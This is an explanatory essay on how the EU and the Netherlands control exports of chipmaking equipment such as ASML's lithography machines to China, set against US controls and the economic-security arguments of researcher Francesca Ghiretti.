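# Francesca Ghiretti on European export controls for semiconductors and critical technology

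## How Europe controls exports of chip technology

Francesca Ghiretti is a researcher at RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND. She works on China and on economic security, meaning policy that protects a country from security risks, shocks and pressure arising through trade, investment and technology. The Conference Board's *Francesca Ghiretti* and Delphi Economic Forum's *Francesca Ghiretti* both describe her as a research leader and the director of an initiative, which the first calls the Economic Security and Resilience Initiative and the second the Economic Security and Strategy Initiative. She previously directed RAND Europe's China Initiative, and her biography at CSIS, a Washington think tank, still lists that post. Before joining RAND, she was an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), where in February 2023 she published a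 report whose subjects included the US chip controls and their effect on partner countries. Her doctorate at King's College London examined how an economic means becomes a security issue, using Chinese investment in the EU as its case. Export controls, which forbid sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence, raise the same question when they apply to commercial machines for making chips.

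### Lithography machines and ASML

A lithography machine prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers by projecting light through a photomask, a transparent plate that carries the pattern. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres or more. The best of them, called immersion machines, keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and print the finest patterns.

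The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*. It also leads in DUV machines, where its only serious rivals are Japanese. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, written in early 2023, reports that in 2019 Dutch and Japanese firms together held more than 99 percent of the world market for the machines that project patterns onto wafers.

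Advanced AI chips contain so many small transistors that a factory needs good lithography to make them in quantity. EUV is the easiest way, but a factory can also expose the same layer several times on an immersion DUV machine, a technique called multi-patterning. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* gives the resolution of two older ASML immersion models as 38 nanometres and describes them as suitable, with multi-patterning, for 7-nanometre-class chips (a generation name that no longer matches any measured width). A ban on EUV alone therefore leaves this method available, and the argument over export controls has been largely about immersion DUV. When that argument began, China had little lithography technology of its own to fall back on. CSIS judged the country's leading lithography firm, SMEE, to be more than fifteen years behind the Dutch and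 Japanese in the chips its machines could produce.

### The US controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules set thresholds at the 16-nanometre generation for logic chips, which do the computing, and at 18 nanometres for one main kind of memory and 128 layers for the other. The Commerce Department listed eleven types of equipment used only for chips beyond those thresholds. It reviewed licence applications from Chinese-owned companies with a "presumption of denial", in effect a ban, and those from foreign-owned factories in China case by case. More ordinary equipment needed a licence only if it was going to a factory that made chips beyond the thresholds.

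Washington also relied on the foreign direct product rule, which applies US law to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. This is an extraterritorial control, meaning that one state controls goods leaving another. The rule had hurt the Chinese telecoms company Huawei from 2020, but it works only where the United States holds something that others cannot replace. *New US Export Controls* (2023), from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) in Berlin, put the US share of chip-equipment supply at 42 percent. That is a strong position, but it has a large gap in lithography.

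The controls thus had two weak points. ASML and its Japanese competitors could keep selling the lithography machines that American firms did not make. They could also start building substitutes for American tools, since the US rules had removed their toughest competitors from a large market. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the missing American equipment alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. CSIS gave no model to support this judgement, but there was a precedent in the satellite market. According to SWP, the American share of that market fell from 73 to 25 percent in the decade after the United States tightened its satellite export controls in 1999 and other countries did not. In January 2023 the United States reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan, which both introduced their own controls later that year.

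### The EU dual-use regulation

A Dutch minister who wants to control exports of a machine has to work within EU law, mainly *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), known as the EU dual-use regulation. Dual-use items are products or technologies with both civilian and military uses. They include software and know-how, so e-mailing a design to a customer in China counts as an export. The regulation applies directly in every member state and sets a common list of controlled items and common procedures, but national governments make the licensing decisions.

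Article 3 requires a licence to export any item in Annex I, the common list, from the EU, whatever the destination. For most of its history, Annex I has copied lists agreed elsewhere. The most important source for chip equipment is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees by consensus on lists of dual-use items to control. It is not a treaty, and each state makes its own licensing decisions. *The power of control*, a 2023 paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), found that adding a new technology to the Wassenaar lists could take around three years. Russia is a member and can block any addition.

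The Dutch could stop EUV exports to China by 2019 but had no ready-made rule for immersion DUV. The Wassenaar entry covered machines that used light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or that could print features of 45 nanometres or less under a set formula. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, and the formula did not account for multi-patterning, so the entry did not cover them.

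The Commission updates Annex I by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states' governments objects. Article 17 ties these updates to commitments that the member states or the EU have accepted in the international regimes and treaties. The November 2025 update applied this condition loosely. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the update added items, including quantum computers and lithography equipment, that the EU's members had endorsed but on which the regimes had failed to reach unanimity.

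**Article 4, the catch-all.** Some goods are on no list and still dangerous in the wrong hands. An exporter needs a licence for them if its national authority gives notice that they are or may be intended for one of these purposes:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them;
- a military end-use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that earlier left a member state without proper authorisation.

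An exporter that knows of such a purpose must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. A member state may also pass a law that applies when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion.

The EU has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, but it is doubtful that this meets the embargo condition. ECFR describes the embargo as non-binding, and the regulation counts only embargoes that rest on a Council decision or common position, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Cooperation in Europe, or a binding UN Security Council resolution. CSIS still expected the Dutch to use Article 4, through the weapons clause, because China runs nuclear and missile simulations on supercomputers. The Dutch government chose Article 9 instead.

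Article 9 allows a member state to keep a national list of items outside Annex I whose export it bans or licenses "for reasons of public security", including the prevention of terrorism, or for human rights considerations. The state must notify the Commission and the other member states without delay and give precise reasons, but it does not need their consent. The Commission publishes the measure. For a government worried about a whole class of machine, a national list is a better tool than the catch-all because every exporter knows in advance what needs a licence, and officials need not tie each shipment to a particular weapon. National lists also fit the EU's habit of naming technologies rather than target countries. Lester (2026) explains in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* that they apply to all destinations outside the EU customs territory unless an entry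 provides otherwise. The July 2026 compilation includes lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. The Dutch list is devoted to chip equipment, including lithography, and the Finnish list covers advanced chips such as graphics processors.

A Dutch listing does not bind Germany or Italy, but Article 10 lets their authorities require a licence for goods on the Dutch list. The Commission must first have published the list, and the authority must have told the exporter that the goods are or may be intended for uses that threaten public security or human rights. A German company with an item on the Dutch list therefore needs no licence under Article 10 until German authorities notify it. The mechanism came into use only after the Commission published its first compilation of national lists in October 2023.

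ECFR pointed to a possible loophole. If ASML sold a machine to a buyer in another EU country, that country's authorities would decide whether it could go on to China. Article 11 partly closes this loophole, since the Dutch may require a licence for the transfer within the EU if the seller or the authority knows that the machine will leave the Union unprocessed. It does not cover a buyer who decides to resell the machine a year later.

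The authority of the member state where the exporter resides or is established grants or refuses the export licence under Article 12. Under Article 15, it must consider all relevant matters, including international commitments, sanctions, national foreign and security policy, the intended end-use and the risk of diversion to someone else. Two governments can apply these criteria to the same machine and reach different decisions.

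Refusals of export licences are rare. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists 487 denials in 2024, worth €0.2 billion, compared with €77.6 billion of authorised trade. China was the largest destination for exports under individual and general licences, with 25 percent of their value. That share excludes global licences, which let one exporter ship a type of goods to several customers or countries and made up 47 percent of all authorised value. The denial figures also exclude sales that companies dropped because they expected a refusal.

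### A worked example

Suppose a Dutch firm wants to ship an immersion DUV machine to a chip factory in China. Its first job is to find out which list the machine is on, and that depends on a few technical values. One is the smallest feature the machine can print, which the rules calculate as

smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and K is a constant that the rule-makers choose. The choice matters a good deal. The Wassenaar entry set K at 0.35. With a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, typical of immersion machines, the result is 50 nanometres, and the machine escapes the 45-nanometre limit. The Dutch list keeps the limit but sets K at 0.25. The same machine now comes out at 36 nanometres and needs a licence.

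The other value is overlay, the accuracy with which the machine lines up a new pattern with one already on the wafer. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) keeps machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres on the national list. It moved another lithography entry, which appears to cover the more precise machines, to Annex I, the EU list. The rule names no models. However, according to ASML's statement in Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands expands chip equipment controls* (2024), the NXT:2000i and its successors already needed a Dutch licence when the government extended the requirement to the older NXT:1970i and 1980i in September 2024. The newer models are therefore probably on the EU list and the two older ones on the national list. A further update of Annex I took effect on 20 November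 2026. The summary in *Check your material master*, by the German customs software maker AEB, mentions new entries for EUV lithography but none for immersion DUV.

Either way, the firm applies in the Netherlands. (Before September 2024 it would have applied to Washington for the 1970i and 1980i, an example of extraterritorial control.) It has to identify the Chinese factory and how the factory will use the machine, normally in a signed end-use statement. Dutch customs administers the licences under rules set by the state secretary for foreign trade at the foreign ministry. Officials then weigh the Article 15 criteria, and might ask what generation of chips the factory makes, who owns it and whether the machine could end up elsewhere. Listing a machine means only that the firm needs a licence to export it. The government decides separately how strictly to treat applications for China, and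 CSIS points out that it could move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without publishing the change.

Other member states have a limited say in Dutch export decisions. For a machine in Annex I, the Dutch must check whether another state has refused a sale of equipment with much the same specifications to the same customer. If one has, they must consult it, but they may still approve the sale if they explain why. A state that fears for its essential security interests can ask the Dutch to refuse a sale, but the talks that follow last at most ten working days and are not binding. Another state can veto a sale only if the machine is on its territory when the firm applies for an individual licence, and it must object within ten working days.

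The Commission is notified of refusals, chairs the group in which national experts compare practice, and can propose adding a type of machine to the common EU list, Annex I. Under the regulation, it cannot issue or block the licence, overturn a Dutch refusal, or remove a machine from the Dutch national list. When part of the Dutch list was added to Annex I in November 2025, the Dutch authorities continued to handle new applications for those machines. Customs replaced existing licences with new ones under EU law for the remaining term, and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs expected no extra paperwork for companies.

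## Ghiretti's case for treating export controls as part of economic security

In *From opportunity to risk*, Ghiretti (2023) treats export controls as one of ten kinds of policy that governments use to protect their economies, alongside investment screening, sanctions and industrial strategy. This implies, though she does not say so, that a government should judge an export rule partly by its effects on trade, on allies and on its own dependence on China.

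### How competition became a security risk

Ghiretti starts by noting that the United States, Europe and Japan once saw China's competitiveness as an economic opportunity and now see it as a security risk. She attributes the change to China's heavy subsidies for its companies, sweeping industrial policy, use of diplomacy for economic goals, and repeated use of trade ties to pressure other countries. The decline of the rules-based trading system made things worse. Reform of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had stalled, and governments that saw competition between the United States and China as zero-sum put their own protection ahead of shared gains. Between 2017 and 2022 they strengthened their economic security measures, mostly without consulting one another.

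China was doing the same. Its Export Control Law, the country's first comprehensive one, includes penalties for importers abroad. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Beijing punish companies in China that comply with foreign sanctions against China. Ghiretti explains these laws partly as a response to Washington and partly as an effort to give existing practices a legal basis.

She compared the measures in a grid covering China, the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia and South Korea. The rows cover inbound and outbound investment screening, export controls, procurement restrictions, sanctions, anti-coercion policy, supply-chain resilience, data protection and cybersecurity, industrial strategy, and "institutionalization", meaning whether a part of government is responsible for economic security. A colour in each cell marks the policy as strong, moderate, weak,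 under discussion or absent.

She also separates defensive policies, which only respond to a threat, from "offensive" ones, which also advance an agenda. In 2023 she classed export controls, investment screening and data protection as defensive, and sanctions and supply-chain resilience as offensive.

The grid makes it easy to compare which policies governments adopted. All seven actors had adopted or strengthened inbound investment screening, but hardly any had done the same for outbound screening. The grid cannot establish why governments adopted these policies, however. Ghiretti says that China was the main trigger, but she also notes that most countries began to examine their supply chains after the disruptions of Covid-19. The pandemic is at least a rival explanation for the supply chain part of the expansion.

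### Three tensions

The new measures pull governments in different directions, and Ghiretti sorts the conflicts into three tensions.

One conflict is between national security and an open economy. China's policy of civil-military fusion, which channels commercial technology into military use, makes it hard to say which products are harmless. The list of dual-use technologies therefore grows, and each addition costs companies sales. Ghiretti writes that economic gains and security costs "cannot be neatly separated". The EU, the United States, Britain and Australia were largely open and are adding restrictions, while Japan and South Korea were still opening their economies and have become more selective about where to continue. She wants economic and security officials to work on such questions together.

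Ghiretti argues that unilateral policy can also damage partners. She cites the US chip controls of October 2022 and the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law whose subsidies encouraged European companies to move operations to the United States. The chip subsidies of the EU, the United States, Japan and South Korea also compete with one another. Ghiretti explains how the Inflation Reduction Act's subsidies hurt Europe but says little about how the chip controls did. One harm from the controls was ASML's dependence on Washington for some of its licences until 2024.

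As a remedy, Ghiretti proposes "collective economic security", a multilateral framework in which governments would coordinate their own measures and their responses to pressure. The existing forums are too exclusive for this. The Trade and Technology Council joined only the EU and the United States, the Quad covers the Indo-Pacific, and only the G7 brought transatlantic and Indo-Pacific countries together. It is less clear how a wider forum would reach decisions. A consensus rule would expose it to the same vetoes as the Wassenaar Arrangement. Ghiretti suggests letting governments choose whether to join responses to economic coercion, such as buying more of the goods that China has stopped importing from a targeted country. That would avoid the veto, but it would also let any country stay out when the cost was high.

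The US named China as the target of its October 2022 controls, and Ghiretti thinks they reflect a wish "to outcompete and contain China". But most other governments did not officially regard China as a national security threat, and their rules affected it only if its conduct fell under them. Ghiretti wanted the EU to stay country-agnostic, mainly because that gives a government more flexibility.

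### Why she adds resilience

Ghiretti extends security beyond weapons, spying and sabotage to include resilience, an economy's ability to withstand shocks and outside pressure. Her example is the European car industry. A German car plant in China may give the Chinese army nothing of use, but if a large part of the industry depends on China, Beijing can threaten that business in a dispute over something else. European governments then have fewer choices.

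South Korea puts the idea into practice. When foreign suppliers meet more than half of the country's need for an item, the government monitors that item and puts it on an early-warning list. Officials identified about 4,000 such items, then added 200 more under wider criteria. They keep the full list secret to avoid revealing the country's weak points. Japan involves itself more closely with individual firms. The government names critical items and draws up an action plan for each, and companies then apply for funding with their own plans.

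Ghiretti bases her approach for the EU on Open Strategic Autonomy, the Union's term for being able to make its own choices while staying open to trade. The Commission had already taken a similar approach when it assessed Europe's strategic dependencies in 2021 and 2022, the second time in areas such as rare earths, chemicals and solar panels. She wants the same reasoning to govern all EU economic security policy. Governments would then judge an investment or a trade rule by whether it leaves Europe freer to act in a crisis, and could intervene before any immediate threat arose.

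Almost any large trading relationship can be called a vulnerability, and an industry that wants protection from competitors will be quick to call it one. Ghiretti partly addresses this risk by concentrating on sensitive technologies and strategic sectors. A numerical test like South Korea's also helps, but it can miss how easily a country could replace its suppliers. A country may be able to switch suppliers within a month for an item it buys 80 percent of abroad, yet have no substitute for one it buys 30 percent of abroad.

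Resilience is also harder to apply to export controls than to supply chains, because most dependence comes from what a country buys and an export control restricts what it sells. A Dutch ban on exporting a lithography machine might preserve a technology that gives Europe bargaining power over China, but might equally provoke China to withhold rare earths that European factories need. Ghiretti's framework includes both effects in the decision, but her 2023 report has no method for weighing them. Resilience also does not fit clearly within the grounds on which Article 9 allows national lists.

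### The proposal on outbound investment

Ghiretti's proposal on outbound investment screening, in which a government reviews its own firms' investments abroad, is the clearest example of her reasoning. Such screening addresses a gap in export controls. A company may need a licence to send a machine to China but be free to invest in a Chinese firm that is trying to build one.

In early 2023, screening outbound investment was a new idea in most advanced economies. Japan and South Korea had minor restrictions from before they opened up, covering foreign banks, weapons manufacturing and narcotics. China had introduced a broader system in 2018 that exempted transactions below $300 million. In the US Senate, Bob Casey and John Cornyn had proposed the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act, which would have covered many kinds of American investment in China and five other countries. Ghiretti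 expected Washington to ask its partners for similar rules, as it had with export controls.

She did not think that the EU should copy the American bill. An EU rule would probably name no country, so officials might have to examine investments anywhere in the world. To keep the work manageable, she proposed the following order:

1. Limit the scheme to direct investment, in which a firm builds or buys a business abroad, and to particular sectors or items.
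2. Have companies notify the authorities of their investments for a time, so that the EU learns what is happening.
3. Decide only then whether a new instrument is needed and what it should look like.

Ghiretti took the notification stage from an Atlantic Council report on a phased American scheme. Ghiretti used Rhodium Group research to choose the sectors. It found that a handful of companies made most of the large European investments in China, concentrated in cars, food, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, and chemicals, so a first survey would take fairly little work. But Rhodium had counted only investments above €1 million, and a small stake in a chip start-up may matter more to security than a large food-processing plant. Ghiretti therefore wanted the EU to also look at small deals in sensitive technologies.

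Ghiretti acknowledged that screening investment could achieve little, because investment is a small part of European companies' exposure to China and most of their dependence would remain. That is a good reason to gather evidence before legislating, though sensitive deals could go through during a slow survey.

The Commission took up the subject within months. Its communication of 20 June 2023 included the idea of controlling outbound investment, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission lays foundations for discussions on strengthening EU's economic security*, which describes greater control over EU investments and exports as the most sensitive of the proposals. Six days earlier, the French journal *Le Grand Continent* had published Ghiretti's article on the EU's own agenda, "Construire la sécurité économique de l'Europe" ("Building Europe's economic security"), according to King's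 College London's *Dr Francesca Ghiretti*.

She then considered whether European governments could carry out what they had announced. In ChinaFile's *What Does It Really Mean for Europe to ‘De-Risk’*, a written discussion from December 2023, she observed that member states already struggled to run investment screening and export controls efficiently. De-risking, the EU's term for reducing dependence on China without cutting ties, would add to this work. Governments had uneven access to the data, if it existed at all, and no agreed method for assessing risk, so two countries could study the same dependency and reach different conclusions.

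### Where the European debate came from

In *Chinese Investments and the Economic Security Turn in Europe* (2025), Ghiretti returned to the screening of foreign investment in Europe. She interviewed 100 scholars, journalists, policymakers and politicians, and analysed the results using securitisation theory, which studies how people come to treat an issue as a security matter. She attributes the change in European views of Chinese investment to China's growing economic presence, persistent non-market practices and use of economic statecraft (economic pressure for political ends), and to Europe's loss of competitiveness.

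The summary in King's College London's *Book launch* presents the making of the screening rules as important to how the EU's economic security approach developed. This is a weaker claim than saying that screening started the debate, and it fits better with her other work. In *The Return of Economic Statecraft*, Ghiretti (2025) names the pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's role in supply chains as the shocks that defined the debate. Both accounts can be true if screening got officials used to treating commerce as a security question and the later shocks widened the range of commerce they worried about. Interviews are better evidence of how the people involved understood the change than of how dangerous the investments were, which securitisation theory does not try to measure.

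### A harder line on means

By September 2025 Ghiretti thought the language of economic security had become too comfortable for Europe. It had let the EU stay within WTO rules by using their national security exceptions to justify investment screening and export controls. Meanwhile, China kept using economic pressure, and the second Trump administration imposed tariffs on its own authority and treated export controls more as bargaining chips than as security tools. In *The Return of Economic Statecraft* she urged the EU to use its economic power to shape outcomes. She argued that economic measures should no longer be a last resort and that Europe needed "greater willingness to act unilaterally when necessary" and more powers for Brussels.

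Ghiretti's emphasis had changed since 2023, when she stressed the harm that unilateral measures do to partners and warned against needless diplomatic escalation. She now accepted more of both risks because she thought the rules protecting a cautious Europe had lost much of their force. She still did not want the EU to copy Washington or Beijing step by step, or to stop caring about rules.

Ghiretti is also still interested in wider coalitions. Ghiretti (2026), in *The EU Needs a Plan for the Age of Strategic Globalization*, calls for a structured partnership with the CPTPP, a trade pact between Britain and eleven countries around the Pacific. Together with the EU, its members account for about 32 percent of world GDP and 37 percent of world trade. The partnership would partly provide the link between Europe and the Indo-Pacific that she wanted in 2023. The two sides opened a dialogue in November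 2025, but she complains that they gave it no roadmap.

Ghiretti's proposals on resilience moved from collecting information to setting binding targets. In *Chemicals*, Ghiretti (2026) examines nitrocellulose, an ingredient of artillery propellant. Europe needs around 20,000 tons a year for its shells and probably makes between 4,500 and 10,000. Producers make it from cotton linters, a by-product of cotton processing, and the head of the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall said in 2024 that more than 70 percent of Europe's supply came from China. The supply of a farm by-product can therefore limit ammunition production, which supports her wider idea of security more strongly than the car plants of 2023 did. The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act aims to keep dependence on any single country below 65 percent, and she wants to extend that ceiling to processed chemicals.

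The most combative of these essays, *Countering China Is No Longer Optional* (Ghiretti, 2026), is from June 2026, when European leaders were debating trade measures against China. Ghiretti asks what a trade war would be meant to achieve. If Europe wants to de-risk, it should use trade barriers to gain time, and success means becoming less dependent, even if the trade deficit barely changes. If it wants to correct the effects of Chinese subsidies and overcapacity, success means fairer prices and better market access, and trade with China might even grow. A tariff that stays until China changes its growth model may suit the second aim, but it gives Brussels little to offer in negotiations over issues such as export licences. Ghiretti puts de-risking first and is prepared to use barriers to bring China into negotiations.

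Two Chinese decrees of April 2026 explain much of her urgency. One allows the authorities to intervene when companies move supply chains away from China, and to treat gathering supply-chain information as an unauthorised investigation. This threatens the kind of fact-finding her 2023 proposal began with. The other lets Beijing forbid entities in China to comply with foreign sanctions and export controls. In mid-May China used this framework to tell domestic entities not to cooperate with an EU subsidy investigation into Nuctech, a Chinese company.

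Ghiretti does not apply the decrees to lithography, but if Beijing barred a Chinese factory from signing an end-use statement, Dutch officials would have to refuse the licence or decide with less information.

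## Should Europe follow US controls and single out China?

### The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023

In late January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of chip-making equipment, but published nothing. Some officials preferred to call the agreement an "understanding" because they still had details to settle, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. The Dutch government announced its plans in a letter to parliament on 8 March. The letter named neither China nor ASML, according to techyes' *Netherlands china chip exports asml ultraviolet lithography*. ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), issued the same day, says the plans would cover the most advanced immersion lithography machines, for which the company would need licences, and the most advanced deposition tools, which lay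 thin films of material on a wafer.

Japan's rules took effect on 23 July and covered more steps of chip production. They listed 23 types of equipment for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. Japan did not name China either, but it offered exporters a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, which did not include China.

The Dutch rules followed on 1 September. *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, describes them as coordinated with Washington and Tokyo. It also connects them with new Dutch powers to block foreign takeovers in strategic sectors and a possible Dutch law to vet students from outside the EU who enrol at technical faculties. Under the Dutch list, ASML needed a licence to send a listed machine to Taiwan as well as to China.

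### Ghiretti's argument for naming no country

Ghiretti's report appeared in February 2023, between the understanding and the Dutch letter. She does not seem to have commented publicly on the Dutch or Japanese rules since, so applying her argument to them is an inference.

Ghiretti argues that the main advantage of a country-agnostic rule is that it leaves a government more room for manoeuvre "without necessarily sacrificing effectiveness". Dutch officials can approve a machine for one Chinese factory and refuse it for another, or refuse a buyer in a third country who seems likely to resell. A law that named China could allow some of this too, but removing the name later would look like a concession.

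She concedes that untargeted rules have two drawbacks. Partners may worry that a government will use the policy against them, and the Dutch list does give officials the legal power to refuse a machine to a chipmaker in South Korea or Taiwan. Untargeted rules also take more work and money, because officials have to examine trade with countries they aren't worried about. The extra burden is probably small for lithography, where few companies can afford the machines, and much larger for something like software, which has thousands of buyers.

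Ghiretti expected pressure for measures aimed directly at China to grow. She wanted the EU to respond with a clearer China strategy with actionable priorities, while keeping its economic security laws focused on issues rather than countries. For export controls, this would mean that the law specifies which machines are controlled, and officials decide how to treat China when they review licences.

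One objection is that such a law is neutral only in form. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes the Dutch and Japanese measures against advanced Chinese factories as often discreet, taken partly under US pressure and meant to limit Chinese retaliation. Japan's simpler procedure for 42 destinations also supports this objection. But it weakens Ghiretti's argument less than it might seem to, because she defends neutral rules as flexible and less provocative and does not claim that they affect every country equally. Accountability is a harder problem, because companies and parliaments cannot easily tell what the government has decided if the rule is public but the policy towards China is not.

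The understanding also drew criticism within Europe. Duchâtel (2023), in *Europe in the New World of Export Controls*, reports accusations that the Dutch had undermined the legitimate purpose of export controls and acted outside the EU framework. Country-neutral wording does not answer the first charge, because a government that restricts a machine for public security still has to explain the danger, even if it doesn't name a country.

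### The American case for closing the gaps

US officials care more about what China can still buy than about the wording. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told a congressional hearing that other countries must not undermine American controls by "backfilling", which means selling China what American firms are barred from selling. He threatened unilateral action if countries including the Netherlands and Japan did not comply (van Gerven, 2025, *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*).

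In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) propose three changes. Governments would control lithography machines by what they can produce, regardless of what the buyer declares. They would apply a presumption of denial to all of China, so that a sale no longer depended on which Chinese company was buying. They would also restrict ASML's servicing of immersion machines already in Chinese factories, because these machines need regular specialist maintenance and a ban on new sales would leave them running.

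There is evidence that the installed machines are a gap in the controls. *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a December 2025 *Financial Times* report that Chinese manufacturers were upgrading old ASML machines to make 7-nanometre chips. These chips are behind the best available but can still advance Chinese AI. CNAS argues that continued sales and servicing therefore harm the Netherlands' own security. For a Dutch audience, this is a better argument than loyalty to an ally.

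Some of this is compatible with Ghiretti's approach. A rule based on what a machine can produce does not single out any country. The Dutch could also make it their licensing policy to presume denial for China without naming China in the law, although a blanket presumption would give up much of the flexibility she values. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many Chinese purchases to refuse and who should decide.

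Closing every gap may also be hard. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the body through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Its control lists grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. Allies quarrelled even though conditions for cooperation were better than they are now. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union, unlike China, was never a large customer for Western chip equipment, but this means that allies give up more sales today. Writing from a US perspective in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting US leadership, so Washington should combine targeted restrictions with investment at home.

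### Did Europe fill the gap?

The best test of Kessler's complaint is *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) collected monthly export figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for 32 products, covering chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment, from the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. They matched these figures to four rounds of US controls between June 2020 and November 2023, leaving out measures against individual Chinese companies. Only the October 2022 and November 2023 rounds restricted equipment.

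Their method is a triple difference. They measure how exports of a restricted product to China changed after the US controls, then compare that with exports of the same product to other countries and with exports of unrestricted chip-related products to China. The model also removes influences such as a general rise in one country's trade with China, or growth in its capacity to make a product. What remains is a coefficient, β, which converts into a percentage:

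effect = 100 × (e^β − 1)

Countries other than the United States exported about 66 percent more equipment to China than the comparison predicts (β = 0.508), or roughly $11.45 billion above the annual average before the controls. The estimate is 139 percent for the EU, 94 percent for Singapore and 65 percent for Japan. Taiwan's equipment exports to China fell by about 38 percent. American chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 percent, depending on the model, but American equipment exports showed no statistically significant change.

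The European figure supports Kessler's case, but the American one complicates it. Backfilling implies that European firms took sales that American firms lost, yet American equipment sales roughly held up, while China's total equipment imports in December 2023 were nearly double those of a year earlier. American firms lost market share mainly because the market grew. ASML's lithography machines also had no American rivals to displace.

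The 66 percent estimate may also be too high, because China was subsidising its chip industry throughout the period and Chinese demand may have shifted towards the products the United States restricted. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in demand across broader product groups, β fell to 0.313, which corresponds to an increase of about 37 percent. The effect is still large and statistically significant, but the trade data do not distinguish types of machine, so they cannot show how much of the increase helped China make advanced chips.

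The timing suggests another cause. The rise in equipment exports became clear about eight months after the controls. For the October 2022 round, that was mid-2023, when Chinese buyers knew that Dutch and Japanese restrictions were coming. The authors suggest that fear of these restrictions accelerated purchases. Part of the effect they attribute to American policy may therefore come from the allies' decision to join it.

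Sander Tordoir, an economist at the Centre for European Reform, also saw stockpiling in the trade figures. In *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit ahead of US-backed*, he attributes a surge in Chinese imports from the Netherlands to a "buying spree" of ASML machines. The machines cost tens of millions of euros each, so a few dozen are enough to move national trade statistics.

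China's share of ASML's total sales rose from about 14 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in 2023 and 36 percent in 2024. The 41 percent often given for 2024 is its share of system sales, which exclude servicing and upgrades. Stockpiling is a likely reason for the rise, though a backlog of older orders would also raise China's share. By October 2024 China was ASML's biggest market, according to Bloomberg's *Tech war ASML CEO sees US pressure building more China semiconductor restrictions*, and the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that much of its business there involved mature chips.

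The Dutch government allowed almost six months between its letter and its rules. A country-agnostic rule gives buyers at least as much warning as one that names China, and either kind would have worked better with a shorter gap.

### From Dutch licensing to the MATCH Act

In September 2024, the Netherlands took over export licensing for ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i machines, which aligned Dutch policy with American policy, according to Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. The Dutch government now decides on licences for ASML's entire immersion line, as van Gerven (2024) points out in *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*. The Netherlands regained authority over the machines by adopting a restriction that the United States had already imposed. In January 2025, it announced tighter controls on other chip-making equipment and software.

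Days before the September announcement, ASML's CEO, Fouquet, said that it was "getting harder and harder" to present the US campaign as a matter of national security, according to van Gerven (2024), in *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as "economically motivated"*. Fouquet had an obvious interest in saying so, but governments that justify controls on public security grounds still have to answer his argument.

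The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bipartisan bill before the US Congress, would take much of this authority away from the Dutch again. It would ban exports of all immersion DUV machines to China, according to van Gerven (2026) in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, and could force allies to adopt American controls. The Munich Eye's *EU concerned over US legislation impacting chip industry* explains that the bill would also affect the maintenance of European equipment.

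The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in May 2026 that the main objection was the bill's extraterritorial reach, and warned of harm to the market position of Dutch firms. In June he made his case to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that by November the Dutch government was calling the bill's reach unacceptable between partners.

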